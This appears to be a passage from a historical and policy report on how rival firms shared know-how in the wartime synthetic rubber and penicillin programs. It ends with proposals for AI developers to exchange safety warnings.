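The Rubber Reserve Company tried to restore the old arrangement through research contracts. It offered each operator money for research in a broadly defined field if the operator made all its results in that field available to every other operator. For GR-S, these contracts replaced the exchange agreement when its last obligations expired in March 1949, so companies continued to share their results.

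The contracts did not cover everything, however, and the parties could disagree about where a field ended, as Goodrich and the government did over isoprene. Companies also did an unknown amount of private research and kept the results to themselves. A newcomer thinking of buying a plant therefore had to consider that a tire company might be about to introduce something better.

### Who bought the plants

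The government had planned since 1946 to sell its plants. Styrene and neoprene had other markets, so it quickly found buyers for four of its five styrene plants and for the neoprene plant, which went to du Pont. For years Phillips was the only company that seemed eager to buy into butadiene and GR-S.

In his 1950 report, Steelman proposed ways to attract newcomers. The government would limit how much capacity one company could buy, offer easier financing to small firms, and get patent owners to define in advance what a "reasonable" royalty was. President Truman endorsed the plan, but the Korean War intervened and the Eisenhower administration did not take it up.

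Under an August 1953 law, a three-member commission advertised the plants and received bids from 35 prospective buyers. Congress had told it to get full value, protect national security and create a competitive industry in which small businesses could get a fair share of the rubber. In January 1955 the commission recommended selling 689,600 tons of GR-S capacity and 90,000 tons of butyl capacity. It said the prices came to about 99% of the plants' depreciated replacement cost.

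Most plants went to the companies that already ran them:

- Standard and its affiliates were the only bidders for the butyl plants.
- Every GR-S plant but one drew a single bid, from the tire or rubber company that operated it. The exception was in Los Angeles, where a Shell subsidiary won because it also wanted the styrene and butadiene plants that supplied it. The commission turned down General Tire's bid for its plant as too low, and no other operator made an offer.
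- Fifteen companies bid for the eight butadiene plants, but only one plant went to a buyer with no connection to its previous operator. That was the plant in Houston, which Sinclair had run and which Food Machinery and Chemical bought.

There were ordinary reasons for this. An operator knew its own plant, and a GR-S plant needed at least $2.5 million a year in working capital. An oil company would not want to buy a butadiene plant that depended on a competitor's refinery for its raw material. But Solo found these reasons insufficient. Ten outsiders bid for the remaining styrene plant and several chemical companies bid for butadiene plants, though none had run such plants before, so inexperience alone could not explain why no outsider wanted a GR-S plant. It also did not explain why the tire companies, which all knew how to make GR-S, never bid against each other. He suggested that the companies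 might have agreed not to compete, but offered no direct evidence.

He was more confident that patents had kept buyers away. When the commission asked what rights companies would claim in the plants, Standard listed 163 patents on butyl and 56 on making and extracting butadiene. General claimed rights to oil-extended rubber. Phillips said it would charge for 21 patents and its trade secrets, and that some of these claims applied to plants run by other companies. Operators had built their own patented methods into the plants, so a new owner might have to pay for them.

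A buyer inherited the free GR-S licenses, but for butadiene and styrene it mostly had only a right to licenses on "reasonable" terms. The commission sent bidders a thick brochure of the old agreements but declined to interpret them, and it passed on the companies' patent claims without saying whether they were valid. Solo thought the officials did not know themselves. After the sale, the new owners threatened one another with lawsuits for some time while they settled who owed what to whom.

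A company that wanted to enter the industry by building its own plant was worse off, because the government had made no provision for it. The company would have to buy its licenses from the companies it meant to compete with.

The government let its research contracts with companies lapse after the sale. It moved the university projects to the National Science Foundation, where a review commission recommended closing the special rubber program in June 1956. The commission also advised selling the Akron laboratories, which had tested the whole industry's rubber since the war. The laboratories had cost about $2 million to build, and Firestone bought them in August 1957 for about $760,000.

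## How drug companies shared penicillin production methods

The Rubber Reserve Company relied on one part-time adviser to pass know-how between companies, while the penicillin program had a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that did much of the early research itself. The laboratory did not sell drugs, so a company could accept its molds and methods without owing a rival anything.

### The Peoria laboratory

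Howard Florey and Norman Heatley arrived in the United States from Oxford in July 1941. Florey's friend John Fulton, a Yale physiologist, took them to Charles Thom at the Department of Agriculture, who sent them to the department's laboratory in Peoria. *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry* (Costello, 1966) reports that Robert Coghill, head of the laboratory's fermentation division, suggested submerged fermentation at their first meeting.

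Heatley stayed to teach the staff what Oxford had learned, while Florey went to see drug companies. Within weeks Andrew Moyer, one of Coghill's colleagues, found that the mold made more penicillin when fed lactose instead of the sucrose Oxford had used. Moyer then tried corn-steep liquor, which produced the tenfold gain. The laboratory had been looking for uses for this by-product and tried it in almost every fermentation. According to Jain's *A Case Study in Scientific Coordination*, Coghill believed that no other laboratory would have found out what the liquor could do. The staff later raised yields again by adding phenylacetic acid, which the mold builds into penicillin.

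Kenneth Raper led the search for a mold that would grow well in a tank. His group found one acceptable strain and kept looking for better ones. Army planes brought back soil from abroad, but the most productive mold came from a rotting cantaloupe in Peoria. Jain credits a laboratory assistant, Mary Hunt, with the find. Scientists at the Carnegie Institution used X-rays to produce a better mutant of the cantaloupe strain, and a University of Wisconsin group improved that mutant with ultraviolet light.

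Producers measured penicillin in units of antibacterial activity, because early samples were too impure to measure usefully by weight. An average patient needed about a million units, equal to roughly 0.6 grams of the pure drug. Sampat (2015), in *Intellectual property rights and pharmaceuticals*, reports that yields rose from 4 units per milliliter of raw broth in 1941 to 900 in 1944. Assuming no losses in purification, treating one patient took 250 liters of broth at the 1941 yield and just over one liter at the 1944 yield.

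### The first exchange agreements

Alfred Newton Richards, who chaired the OSRD's Committee on Medical Research, was an old friend of Florey's and trusted his judgment. On October 8, 1941, Richards brought representatives of Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to Washington to compare their research with the government's.

They met again in New York ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, this time with the company heads. Coghill described the gains from corn-steep liquor. George Merck, who had doubted that fermentation could supply enough penicillin, said that if his company's laboratory could confirm the results, the industry would make the kilogram that Florey wanted. According to Costello, the companies also received copies of the Department of Agriculture's patent application on submerged fermentation. They therefore had a written description of the most promising method two and a half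 years before there was enough penicillin for even limited sales to civilian hospitals.

The companies agreed to put research teams on the problem and report their findings to Richards's committee, but they would keep working separately. Costello and Jain describe the committee as a clearinghouse that passed each company's results to the others. According to the American Chemical Society, the committee needed a company's permission to do this, so a company could keep its promise to inform the government without telling its rivals anything.

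Merck and Squibb signed a collaborative agreement in February 1942, and the American Chemical Society says that Pfizer joined them in September. But Costello quotes a letter of August 1943 in which Richards described less cooperation. Of seven companies, only Merck and Squibb were sharing information under what Richards believed was a formal agreement. Pfizer shared "to some extent" with Merck and was considering sharing with Squibb. "Otherwise, there is no pooling," he wrote. Richards was trying to coordinate research on making penicillin chemically, so he may not have been describing fermentation. Still, the letter shows that the December 1941 meeting had done little to open the companies' laboratories to one another.

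Merck's pilot plant grew several hundred liters of culture a week in flasks and trays. By March 1942 there was enough penicillin to treat one woman in Connecticut, and by June Merck had supplied the drug for ten more patients. Heatley spent several months at Merck, where he introduced Oxford's test for the strength of a sample. A technician puts the sample in a small cup on a plate of bacteria and measures the clear ring that forms around it. The whole industry soon adopted the test, which, like the common recipe for GR-S, let companies compare their results.

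### The War Production Board takes charge

At Bushnell General Hospital in Utah, Army doctors gave penicillin to more than 200 wounded soldiers with bone infections. It succeeded where sulfa drugs, the main antibacterial medicines of the time, had failed. The Army now considered penicillin vital, but in May 1943 the Army Service Forces' *ASF Monthly Report, Section 7, Health* (1943) described the supply as enough "only for experimental work".

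When the WPB took over that year, it considered more than 175 companies and chose 21, with Albert Elder in charge of the program. According to *Ensuring that intellectual property rights aren't a barrier to scaling-up* (Garrison, 2021), the board looked for experience with penicillin or other biological products, knowledge of fermentation, trained staff and suitable facilities. Schenley Laboratories, one of the 21, used the government's choice as a selling point in a wartime advertisement, reproduced in the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic*.

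The board had a great deal of influence because it controlled scarce materials. In May 1943 it granted the chosen companies AA-1 priority, the highest wartime rating. A company without priority would have struggled to build a plant, since penicillin makers competed with other war work for equipment. They sometimes competed with the laboratories developing the atomic bomb, according to MIT Technology Review's *Medicine's Manhattan Project* (1999). The Army's supply organization helped producers obtain equipment, and a government research office worked on production bottlenecks.

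The government also reduced the companies' financial risk. Jain reports that the program built 21 plants in about a year with $20 million in funding. According to Sampat, the WPB helped companies obtain money, and the government let them write off some construction costs quickly, which reduced their taxes in the plants' first years.

The companies could also count on selling whatever they made. On July 16, 1943, the WPB's Order M-338 divided all penicillin among the Army, the Navy, the Public Health Service and Richards's committee, which used its share for clinical testing. The government bought from a few companies at first, and eventually from any that could show they were able to make the drug. In May 1944 the WPB opened an office in Chicago to distribute the growing civilian supply to 1,000 selected hospitals.

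These terms avoided one weakness of the rubber contracts, which did not reward operators for efficiency. A penicillin company sold what it made, so a better strain gave it more to sell from the same tank. But this also gave it a reason to keep its best methods secret.

### What the companies shared and what they kept

Elder thought one producer might find an improvement big enough for the country to meet its needs quickly if every plant adopted it. The WPB therefore gave producers the results of government research and asked them to share their own scientific findings and know-how. It arranged monthly meetings for them to discuss production methods, and the Justice Department exempted the meetings from the antitrust laws.

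| Material shared | Source | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Mold strains | Peoria and other public and university research | All producers |
| Methods of feeding the mold | Peoria | Four companies in December 1941, later all producers |
| Patent application on submerged fermentation | Department of Agriculture | Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle |
| Test of penicillin's strength | Oxford, through Heatley | Merck, then the whole industry |
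| Company research reports | Each company | The government, and rivals if the company agreed |
| Production know-how | Companies, at the monthly meetings | Other producers, though the larger companies held some back |

Garrison, citing the historian Peter Neushul, writes that Merck, Pfizer and Squibb were reluctant to share everything. Neushul also wrote that every company had access to the techniques and productive strains. Both can be true if the companies shared the general methods, many of which came from government research, but withheld some details of how they ran their own plants.

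Running a large tank took a lot of know-how, and John L. Smith of Pfizer complained that the mold was "as temperamental as an opera singer". Workers put spores into a vat of about 8,000 gallons and let the mold grow for 48 hours. A giant "egg beater" stirred the broth, streams of sterile air supplied oxygen, and refrigerated coils controlled the temperature. The air made the corn-steep liquor foam badly until Squibb found a chemical that prevented it. Other molds or bacteria could spoil the batch. Workers then had to extract the penicillin, and could lose two-thirds of it because the drug was unstable and sensitive to heat.

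The exchange also included Britain and Canada. In February 1944 a spokesman for Britain's Ministry of Supply told Parliament that the three countries were trading information and reports and sending experts to visit one another, according to Hansard (1944), Parliament's official record. Hansard also records that W. R. Boon of Imperial Chemical Industries and Harry Jephcott of Glaxo were in the United States at the time, studying penicillin production for the ministry.

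### Output and price

Pfizer built a 7,000-gallon fermenter in the autumn of 1943 and opened its Brooklyn plant, with fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks, on March 1, 1944. The plant was soon making five times as much penicillin as the company had expected. Jain reports that it produced most of the penicillin that Allied troops took ashore in Normandy that June.

National output rose much faster than synthetic rubber's had:

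| Month | Units produced | Patients this could treat, at a million units each |
|---|---|---|
| May 1943 | 60 million | 60 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | about 117,500 |
| June 1945 | 646.8 billion | about 646,800 |

The American Chemical Society puts annual penicillin production at 21 billion units in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. It reports that the price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949, and Costello gives a price of 30 cents for 1947. At these prices, the penicillin for an average patient cost about $200 in 1943, $3 in 1947 and less than $1 in 1949.

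### Process patents and British resentment

Nobody held a patent on penicillin itself. Oxford had decided not to seek one, and the drug was no longer patentable in the United States by the time it arrived there. Inventors could still patent ways of making it, and the most important early methods came from the laboratory in Peoria. Bud (2011) writes in *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics* that the laboratory's discoveries were by law in the public domain within the United States. Costello says that the Department of Agriculture held patents on submerged fermentation and licensed them free to all qualified applicants. On either account, American producers could use the methods without paying.

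Sampat says the government forced companies to exchange process technology, including some they had patented. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* describes the wartime policy as effectively compulsory licensing, because companies had to license their penicillin patents to the government. But Garrison finds no sign that patents hampered anyone in the American program, so the government may seldom have needed to compel companies to share.

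Foreign patents caused more trouble. Moyer applied for overseas patents on methods developed at Peoria, where Heatley had worked with the staff, and the failure to acknowledge the British contribution caused lasting anger in Britain. An American scientist had already shocked the British by patenting a way of enriching food with vitamin D that drew on British research. One civil servant found it "intolerable" that Britain should have to pay "a tribute to a foreigner" to use the vitamin.

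After the war, many people in Britain suspected that the country was paying royalties on penicillin. Glaxo did pay Merck about half a million pounds in the decade to 1956, roughly 3% of Glaxo's net profits. But Bud reports that Merck had contested Moyer's foreign patents and did not enforce rights in Britain. When Merck investigated the complaints, it confirmed that British companies were paying for unpatented know-how about submerged fermentation. They were free to use the process but needed help to run it well.

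When India wanted a penicillin plant, Merck offered its know-how in return for 15 years of royalties and further payments after that. The World Health Organization and UNICEF offered equipment, funding and technical help for a public plant that would share its improvements with other public plants. India chose the WHO and UNICEF offer, and the plant began large-scale production in 1955.

Discussing Oxford's Covid-19 vaccine in 2020, the university's head, Louise Richardson, promised not to repeat "the mistake of the early 40s", when, she said, Oxford's academics had handed all the rights to American companies. The British government changed its approach in 1949, when it set up a public corporation to manage patents. The corporation later patented and licensed Oxford's work on cephalosporins, another family of antibiotics.

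### Did open exchange drive the success?

The historian Roswell Quinn attributes the program's success to public stewardship and the open exchange of scientific information. He contrasts the program with modern attempts to revive antibiotic research through financial incentives. Garrison quotes Quinn as writing that sharing know-how ensured "industry-wide adoption of the most valuable wartime developments".

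Quinn's case is strongest on public research. Costello reports that a million units of penicillin took about 210 liters of broth in the early years, but only half a liter in 1945. At the early yield, June 1945's output would have required about 136 million liters. At the 1945 yield, it would have required about 323,000 liters, which would have fit in the 14 tanks at Pfizer's Brooklyn plant. This calculation ignores differences between plants, but it shows that larger tanks alone could not have produced the increase. Much of the gain came from better strains and better ways of feeding them, which public and university laboratories developed and the government made available to everyone.

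It's harder to show that exchange between the companies made a large difference. If one Pfizer plant supplied most of the penicillin for the Normandy landings, Pfizer's own skill must explain a good deal. Bud traces that skill to 1917, when the government chemist James Currie discovered a productive way to make citric acid with a mold. Currie then moved to Pfizer, where he could not get deep tanks to work for citric acid and used shallow trays instead. In 1929 the company began growing mold in stirred, aerated flasks of about one liter to make gluconic acid, an industrial cleaner. Costello describes Pfizer's citric acid process as deep fermentation, but according to Bud's more detailed account, the relevant experience came from gluconic acid.

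Telling a company about a production method did not ensure that it would adopt the method or run it well. Lederle received the same patent application as Pfizer in December 1941, yet it entered the market with surface culture and had left the market by 1947. Costello says Merck also began production with surface culture, although MIT Technology Review describes tanks holding thousands of liters at Merck's New Jersey plant.

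Experience with growing molds was not enough on its own. Konrad Bernhauer, a chemist at the German University in Prague, was among the world's leading experts on growing them in liquid, and Pfizer had licensed one of his patents in 1932. He joined the SS in 1939 and developed his own deep-fermentation process for penicillin after learning of Oxford's work. Bud reports that Germany gave the effort little priority until the very end of the war, when it was too late. Pfizer had better resources and could also use Moyer's findings from Peoria.

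The timing suggests that materials and money also mattered. The companies had agreed to report their research in December 1941, but in May 1943 they were still making only enough penicillin to treat about 60 patients a month. Output rose sharply after the WPB gave producers priority for equipment and took charge of distributing the drug. Exchange may still have been important, since the monthly producers' meetings belonged to the same program and Peoria had needed time to find better molds. But the timing is hard to reconcile with Quinn's contrast between openness and financial incentives. Sampat, citing the economist Peter Temin, writes that wartime subsidies and a guaranteed market made the work profitable even though nobody could patent the drug. Sampat also quotes another historian, who described companies jumping onto "a lucrative bandwagon".

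Florey gave the companies much of the credit. In 1949 he wrote that "too high a tribute cannot be paid" to their enterprise and energy, and that without them there would not have been enough penicillin for all the severe casualties in Normandy. His view deserves weight because he had tried and failed to get the drug made in large quantities in Britain.

Public research probably contributed more than the exchange between rivals, and neither would have been enough without government priorities and a guaranteed market. Sharing company know-how may have been most useful after June 1944, when newer producers had the most to learn. Monthly output rose more than fivefold in the following year, but new plants and even better strains also contributed, so it's hard to say how much the exchange added.

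### After the controls ended

The government lifted its remaining restrictions on March 15, 1945, and pharmacies began selling penicillin bought from their normal suppliers. By 1949 American companies were making about 133 trillion units a year, roughly 20 times as much as in 1945. At each year's prices, US output was worth about $4 million in 1943 and at most about $133 million in 1949, even though each dose had become very cheap.

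By Costello's count, the number of manufacturers fell from 17 in 1944 to 14 in 1950. Wyeth and Merrell entered the business, while Lederle, Ben Venue, Hoffmann-La Roche, Sterling, and Sharp and Dohme left. At least two of the five that left had used the older surface method. Many more companies bought penicillin in bulk and sold it under their own labels, 27 in 1950 and 45 in 1956.

Several of the largest manufacturers, including Pfizer and Merck, had no sales force that could promote a brand to doctors and sold mainly to packagers. No manufacturer could use a patent on the drug to keep others out, so none could control the price. John McKeen, Pfizer's president, said that making penicillin and streptomycin was a way to "lose your shirt in a hurry".

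Streptomycin was a new antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis. Selman Waksman's laboratory at Rutgers University discovered it by screening microbes from soil, and Merck, which helped pay for the research, had a right to the patents. Waksman worried about giving one company control of such an important drug. Rutgers persuaded Merck to accept a non-exclusive license in return for a $500,000 reduction in royalties. Eight companies made streptomycin, and its price soon fell, as penicillin's had.

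The companies then looked for antibiotics they could keep to themselves. Lederle introduced chlortetracycline in 1948, Parke-Davis introduced chloramphenicol in 1949, and Pfizer followed with oxytetracycline. All three drugs worked against a wider range of bacteria than penicillin did. Each company patented its drug and was its only producer. The companies also hired large sales forces. By one estimate that Sampat cites, drug companies came to spend 30 to 35% of their sales revenue on marketing and 10 to 16% on research.

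Costello argues that competition in penicillin encouraged this research. Merck, Lederle and Parke-Davis, which brought the first three important new antibiotics to market, had all found penicillin unprofitable, while companies that had started with the more efficient tanks made only minor advances. Pfizer is a partial exception, since it had led the industry in using tanks and then developed oxytetracycline. Still, low profits on penicillin did not discourage the industry from doing research. A drug company could still earn a large reward by inventing a different medicine, whereas a rubber company in the government's program had to share its work on general-purpose rubber.

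Costello found that important new antibiotics appeared less often once companies had secured their patent monopolies. The monopolies may have reduced the pressure to invent. But Waksman's screening method had made the first discoveries much easier, and companies may have found the drugs that were easiest to find first.

The shift to patents led to a dispute over tetracycline, a close relative of the new drugs. Pfizer obtained the basic patent in 1955, after several companies had been selling the drug for about a year. The Federal Trade Commission charged that the patented method was too obvious to count as an invention, according to Time's *Government Dissent on Wonder Drugs*, and accused the leading producers of fixing prices. The companies denied the charges, and McKeen said Pfizer had never misused its patents and had no monopoly.

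## The joint search for synthetic penicillin

While companies were learning to grow the penicillin mold in tanks, chemists in Britain and the United States were trying to work out the structure of the penicillin molecule so that they could build it from ordinary chemicals instead, as manufacturers already did with sulfa drugs. *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* (Sampat, 2022) reports that the Committee on Medical Research, the part of the OSRD that Alfred Newton Richards chaired, favored this route from the beginning. Drug companies accepted stricter terms for this work than they had for fermentation. Nine signed contracts that required them to report their findings every month and allowed the government to pass the reports to their rivals.

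### Why officials expected a chemical route

A gram of crude material from fermentation cost at least $100 and contained only about 5% penicillin on average, according to Short (2021) in *Antibacterial Warfare*. Biochemists in both countries thought they could synthesize the drug fairly soon. Some promised results within months, according to Gross and Sampat (2022) in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*.

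Synthesis was also insurance in case the mold never yielded enough of the drug, since nobody knew in 1941 whether it would. Having an alternative would make it easier for Richards to promise Howard Florey help with fermentation. The OSRD often backed competing methods when it could not tell which would work. In May 1942, for example, it was supporting five ways of making material for an atomic bomb.

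The optimism about penicillin did not last. By April 1944 a trade press headline was quoting Roger Adams, a chemist who advised the OSRD, as saying that a synthesis was not "just around corner". *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983), the main history of the program, cites the headline in its notes.

### Monthly reports between rivals

Several companies were already working on synthesis with their own money when the government began to organize the research in the autumn of 1943. In October the companies wrote to Richards with the terms they wanted. In November Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the OSRD, asked Adams and two other scientists to recommend laboratories. The three seem to have replied within two days, and Swann suggests that they may have relied on what they already knew about the manufacturers. On December 7 Donald Nelson, the WPB's chairman,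 signed a proposal for the collaboration, which was meant to protect the companies from antitrust suits. Historians disagree about whether it fully protected them before June 1944.

The American contractors were Abbott, Lilly, Merck, Parke-Davis, Pfizer, Squibb, Upjohn, Winthrop and its partner Heyden, Cornell University, the University of Michigan and a Department of Agriculture laboratory. The Medical Research Council organized the British side. The official scientific account, edited by Clarke, Johnson and Robinson (1949), includes work from 23 laboratories in the two countries.

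The OSRD's model contract survives as an appendix to the UK Government's *Agreement between His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom and the Government* (1946). It set up the exchange as follows:

1. On signing, a company told the OSRD everything it knew about purifying penicillin and about its structure. This included what it had learned under private agreements with other companies.
2. On the 15th of each month it reported its progress, and it reported sooner if it found something new. Officials could inspect its work and records.
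3. The OSRD passed information from these reports to the other contractors "with the utmost dispatch".
4. At least once a month, the American and British governments exchanged what their laboratories had found, and each passed the other's results on to its own participants.

The OSRD and the Medical Research Council controlled who saw the reports. They could release the information only to organizations that had accepted comparable patent terms. A company could show it only to employees assigned to the work, needed written permission to give a foreigner access to it, and had to remove anyone the OSRD considered undesirable. Both governments also kept patent applications secret. Chemists outside the program therefore couldn't use the findings or point out mistakes in them.

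In practice, rivals may have received less than the contract allowed. Sampat writes that the OSRD condensed the companies' reports and passed on general information without compromising any company's proprietary position. The contract also covered only purification, structure and synthesis, so companies did not have to explain how they ran their fermentation tanks, the part of the business that was about to make money.

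The exchange ran from December 1, 1943, to October 31, 1945. The two governments signed an agreement on its terms only in January 1946 and applied it retroactively, so the laboratories shared secrets for 23 months with only an understanding in place.

The cost is hard to establish because companies paid for much of the work themselves. Gross and Sampat say that the OSRD gave companies token contracts with no funding, mainly to arrange licenses and the flow of information. Elsewhere they write that the government invested considerable sums in synthesis, and some of that may have gone to the universities. The government's total must have been well under the roughly $21 million that the Committee on Medical Research spent on all its wartime contracts.

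### Who would own a synthetic process?

The OSRD had two standard clauses on inventions. Its original "short form" let the government decide whether to patent an invention and who would own the patent. Several companies refused to sign it because the government was asking them to take their best scientists off their own projects, and they could end up barred from using their own inventions while their competitors held licenses. The OSRD then wrote a "long form", under which the contractor had the first right to patent its inventions and the government could use them free for national defense.

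The OSRD used the long form for most industrial research but kept the short form for medicine, where universities rarely sought patents. Neither form suited synthetic penicillin. Companies that had already spent their own money would not leave ownership entirely to the government, but under the long form one company could have patented a process that it had built on its rivals' reports. The OSRD wrote a third set of terms:

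| | Short form | Long form | Synthetic penicillin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of an invention | Whoever the government chose | The contractor | The company, unless the invention drew on information from the exchange. The OSRD's director then decided |
| Government's rights | Control of the patent | Free use for defense | Free use for defense |
| Rivals' access | Up to the government | None guaranteed | A license if the director required it, for a royalty of at most 5% |

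If Merck reported a new way of breaking penicillin into its parts, and Squibb later worked out a step in the synthesis, Bush would decide whether Squibb had drawn on Merck's report. If it had, he would decide whether anyone should patent the step and how to divide the rights between the two companies. If Squibb had found the step independently, it would keep the patent, but Bush could still order it to license the patent to Pfizer. The companies agreed in advance to treat his judgment as final.

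These terms gave companies a reason to report findings promptly, because a reported finding could earn a company a share in later inventions. But reading rivals' reports was also risky, since a company could lose control of an invention it might otherwise have owned outright.

The 5% limit applied to the licensee's lowest wholesale price. The contract set this limit separately for each company, so a manufacturer that needed patents from three companies could have owed as much as 15%. That was still far less than a patent owner might have charged for the only practical way to make the drug.

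Bush promised to balance "reasonable profits" against "reasonable prices". He sympathized with companies that had invested early. In a letter about fermentation, he complained that the companies had not made their manufacturing methods generally available, but thought it would "hardly be equitable" to ask them to give their knowledge to newcomers.

A British discovery could lead to an American patent, or an American discovery to a British one, so the two governments also had to agree on who would judge each side's contributions. Each government would assess contributions to patents in its own country after consulting the other, and they would decide jointly about patents elsewhere. Garrison describes a rejected proposal for a national trust that would have held every penicillin patent. The governments instead negotiated licenses that depended on how much each company had contributed. Merck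 was the only company to receive free rights to all the relevant patents for all purposes. Companies judged to have contributed less received narrower rights, such as free licenses to publicly held patents only. Nobody found a commercial process for synthesizing penicillin, so the companies never had to operate under these unequal rights.

### The structure and the synthesis

To plan a synthesis, chemists needed to know how the atoms in penicillin were joined. They broke the molecule into fragments, identified them, and tried to infer how the fragments had fitted together. Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain, biochemists in Florey's group at Oxford, proposed in late 1943 that the molecule contained a beta-lactam, a ring of four atoms. This was correct, but Merck's chemists could not confirm it. The Oxford and American molds also made penicillins with the same core but different side chains, which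 made the results harder to compare.

The argument lasted until early 1945, when crystallographers at Oxford confirmed the ring. They passed X-rays through penicillin crystals and worked out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. For more than half of the 23-month exchange, chemists had not known for certain the structure of the molecule they were trying to make.

By the end of the war the researchers had made only traces of synthetic penicillin. There was still no practical process in December 1945, when the American government withdrew its support. John Sheehan, who had worked on the problem at Merck during the war, completed the first practical laboratory synthesis in 1957 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By then fermented penicillin was so cheap that a synthetic version could not compete.

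The research was still useful. Swann, whom Sampat quotes, argues that the wartime work "paved the way" for the semisynthetic penicillins that followed in the 1950s. Chemists make these by modifying the natural molecule, and they need to know its structure to do so.

### Did pooling fail, or was the chemistry too hard?

Gross and Sampat, following Swann, attribute the failure to unexpected scientific difficulties, too little sharing between the British and American efforts, and a shortage of penicillin for experiments.

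The chemistry was probably the main problem. Penicillin's four-atom ring is strained and breaks open easily, so the harsh reagents chemists normally used could destroy the molecule they were trying to make. Even after the wartime findings were published in 1949 and any chemist could read them, eight more years passed before Sheehan succeeded. The delay makes the synthesis look somewhat harder than it was, because few people had a reason to keep trying once penicillin was cheap.

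Some evidence also counts against the exchange. It began late, since Richards had found almost no pooling among the companies as recently as August 1943. But both sides in the dispute over the ring knew of the Oxford structure, so secrecy doesn't fully explain their disagreement. They could not agree on what the evidence meant until the X-ray work settled it.

An earlier mistake shows that shared information can also mislead. Penicillin contains sulfur, but chemists at Oxford and Squibb at first left it out of their formulas, even though the Oxford group had a test result that pointed to it. Swann suggests that both groups dismissed the possibility because earlier publications had said there was no sulfur. More frequent contact between the two laboratories might have exposed the error sooner.

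### Did it hold back fermentation?

Fear that synthetic penicillin would make fermentation plants worthless may have slowed investment in them, Gross and Sampat report, citing Neushul. But most companies built plants anyway. According to figures in Swann's notes, 13 companies paid for their own plants, four relied entirely on government help and two combined their own money with federal support. The formal synthesis program began in December 1943, months after the WPB started expanding fermentation, so the synthesis contracts cannot explain the slow progress before then.

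The program probably took few people away from fermentation, because breeding molds and running tanks required different skills from working out a molecule's structure. But the two efforts did compete for penicillin. The entire American output of May 1943 was about 36 grams of pure drug. An average patient needed 0.6 grams, so each gram a chemist used up in experiments could have treated one or two people. A year later the country was making the equivalent of about 70 kilograms a month, and this conflict had largely disappeared.

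### What economists have measured

The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat have studied what happened after the war in the fields the OSRD supported. Their work measures the effects of public funding and coordination, not the effects of rivals sharing secrets. They count a university funded to study burns as supported in the same way as a drug company that reported to its competitors, and their data do not show how much any company disclosed.

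Their first study, which Sampat summarizes, used 2,254 OSRD contracts with 461 organizations. They ranked technical fields by the share of American patents from 1941 to 1948 that came out of OSRD contracts. Then they compared patenting by American and foreign inventors at the US patent office before and after the war. In the most heavily supported quarter of fields, American patenting rose by 50 to 60% relative to the least supported fields, and the difference lasted for decades. The comparison with foreign inventors removes growth common to all countries, but it does not by itself rule out other American causes, such as Cold War military spending.

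Patents are a poor measure of the medical program, which produced nearly 2,500 publications but only 81 patents. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, therefore matched 590 medical contracts to the subject headings that librarians use to index medical research. They compared subjects that had at least one contract with subjects that had none, using 5.5 million scientific publications from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form, their model is:

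*Y*ₘₜ = *β*ₜ*C*ₘ + *α*ₘ + *δ*ₜ + *ε*ₘₜ

*Y*ₘₜ is a near-logarithmic measure of the number of publications on subject *m* in year *t*. *C*ₘ is 1 if the subject had a contract and 0 otherwise. *α*ₘ accounts for lasting differences between subjects, *δ*ₜ accounts for changes that affected all subjects in a given year, and *ε*ₘₜ is the remaining error. The result of interest is *β*ₜ, the extra growth since 1930 in subjects that had contracts. Because *C*ₘ records only whether a contract existed, an unfunded penicillin contract counts as much as a large grant.

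The effect was largest in subjects that scientists had barely studied before 1940. Among these, subjects with contracts had 50 to 100% more publications a year than before the war, and the numbers stayed high until at least 1970. Well-established subjects also grew quickly during the war, but they had already been growing, and they fell back to their 1940 level by 1970. Gross and Sampat found no similar effect for the medical problems of the First World War, when the government did not fund research in this way, which makes it less likely that war alone drew scientists to these subjects. The results also held after allowing for later funding from the National Institutes of Health.

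Supported categories of drugs also produced one or two more new drugs a year in the 1950s than other categories. At the peak, companies with medical research contracts or a place in the WPB's penicillin program were 25 percentage points more likely than other drug companies to introduce a new drug in a given year.

The result for companies is harder to interpret because officials had chosen many of them for their existing abilities. Pfizer's skill in fermentation, for instance, would have helped it after the war anyway. Gross and Sampat do find that the chosen companies' patents began to cite scientific research much more often during and after the war, with no such trend beforehand. This suggests that the war changed how these companies worked, but the cause could have been government contracts, new staff, experience with penicillin or contact with other companies' scientists.

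## Proposals and legal powers for combining AI developers' work

A handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most advanced AI models. Their most valuable secret is a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The companies also guard their methods, such as how they choose training data or fix a training run that has gone wrong. These methods are know-how, like a tire maker's compounding recipes.

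Some people who want AI developers to combine their work would have them only warn one another of dangers, while others want a single government project.

### Sharing warnings

Rivals Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated in the most limited way on December 5, 2026, when they coordinated a security warning without pooling their models or research staffs. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. Each also moved up its own switch to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, to the first half of 2027.

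The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives developers a regular way to pass on warnings. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in their models. A company gives up little by sharing such information. For example, it can tell a rival that a certain trick makes models explain how to build a weapon, and the rival can fix the flaw without learning how the company trains its models.

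Antitrust law rarely prevents such exchanges. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes most of the remaining legal risk for sharing information about cyber threats, but its protections expire on December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

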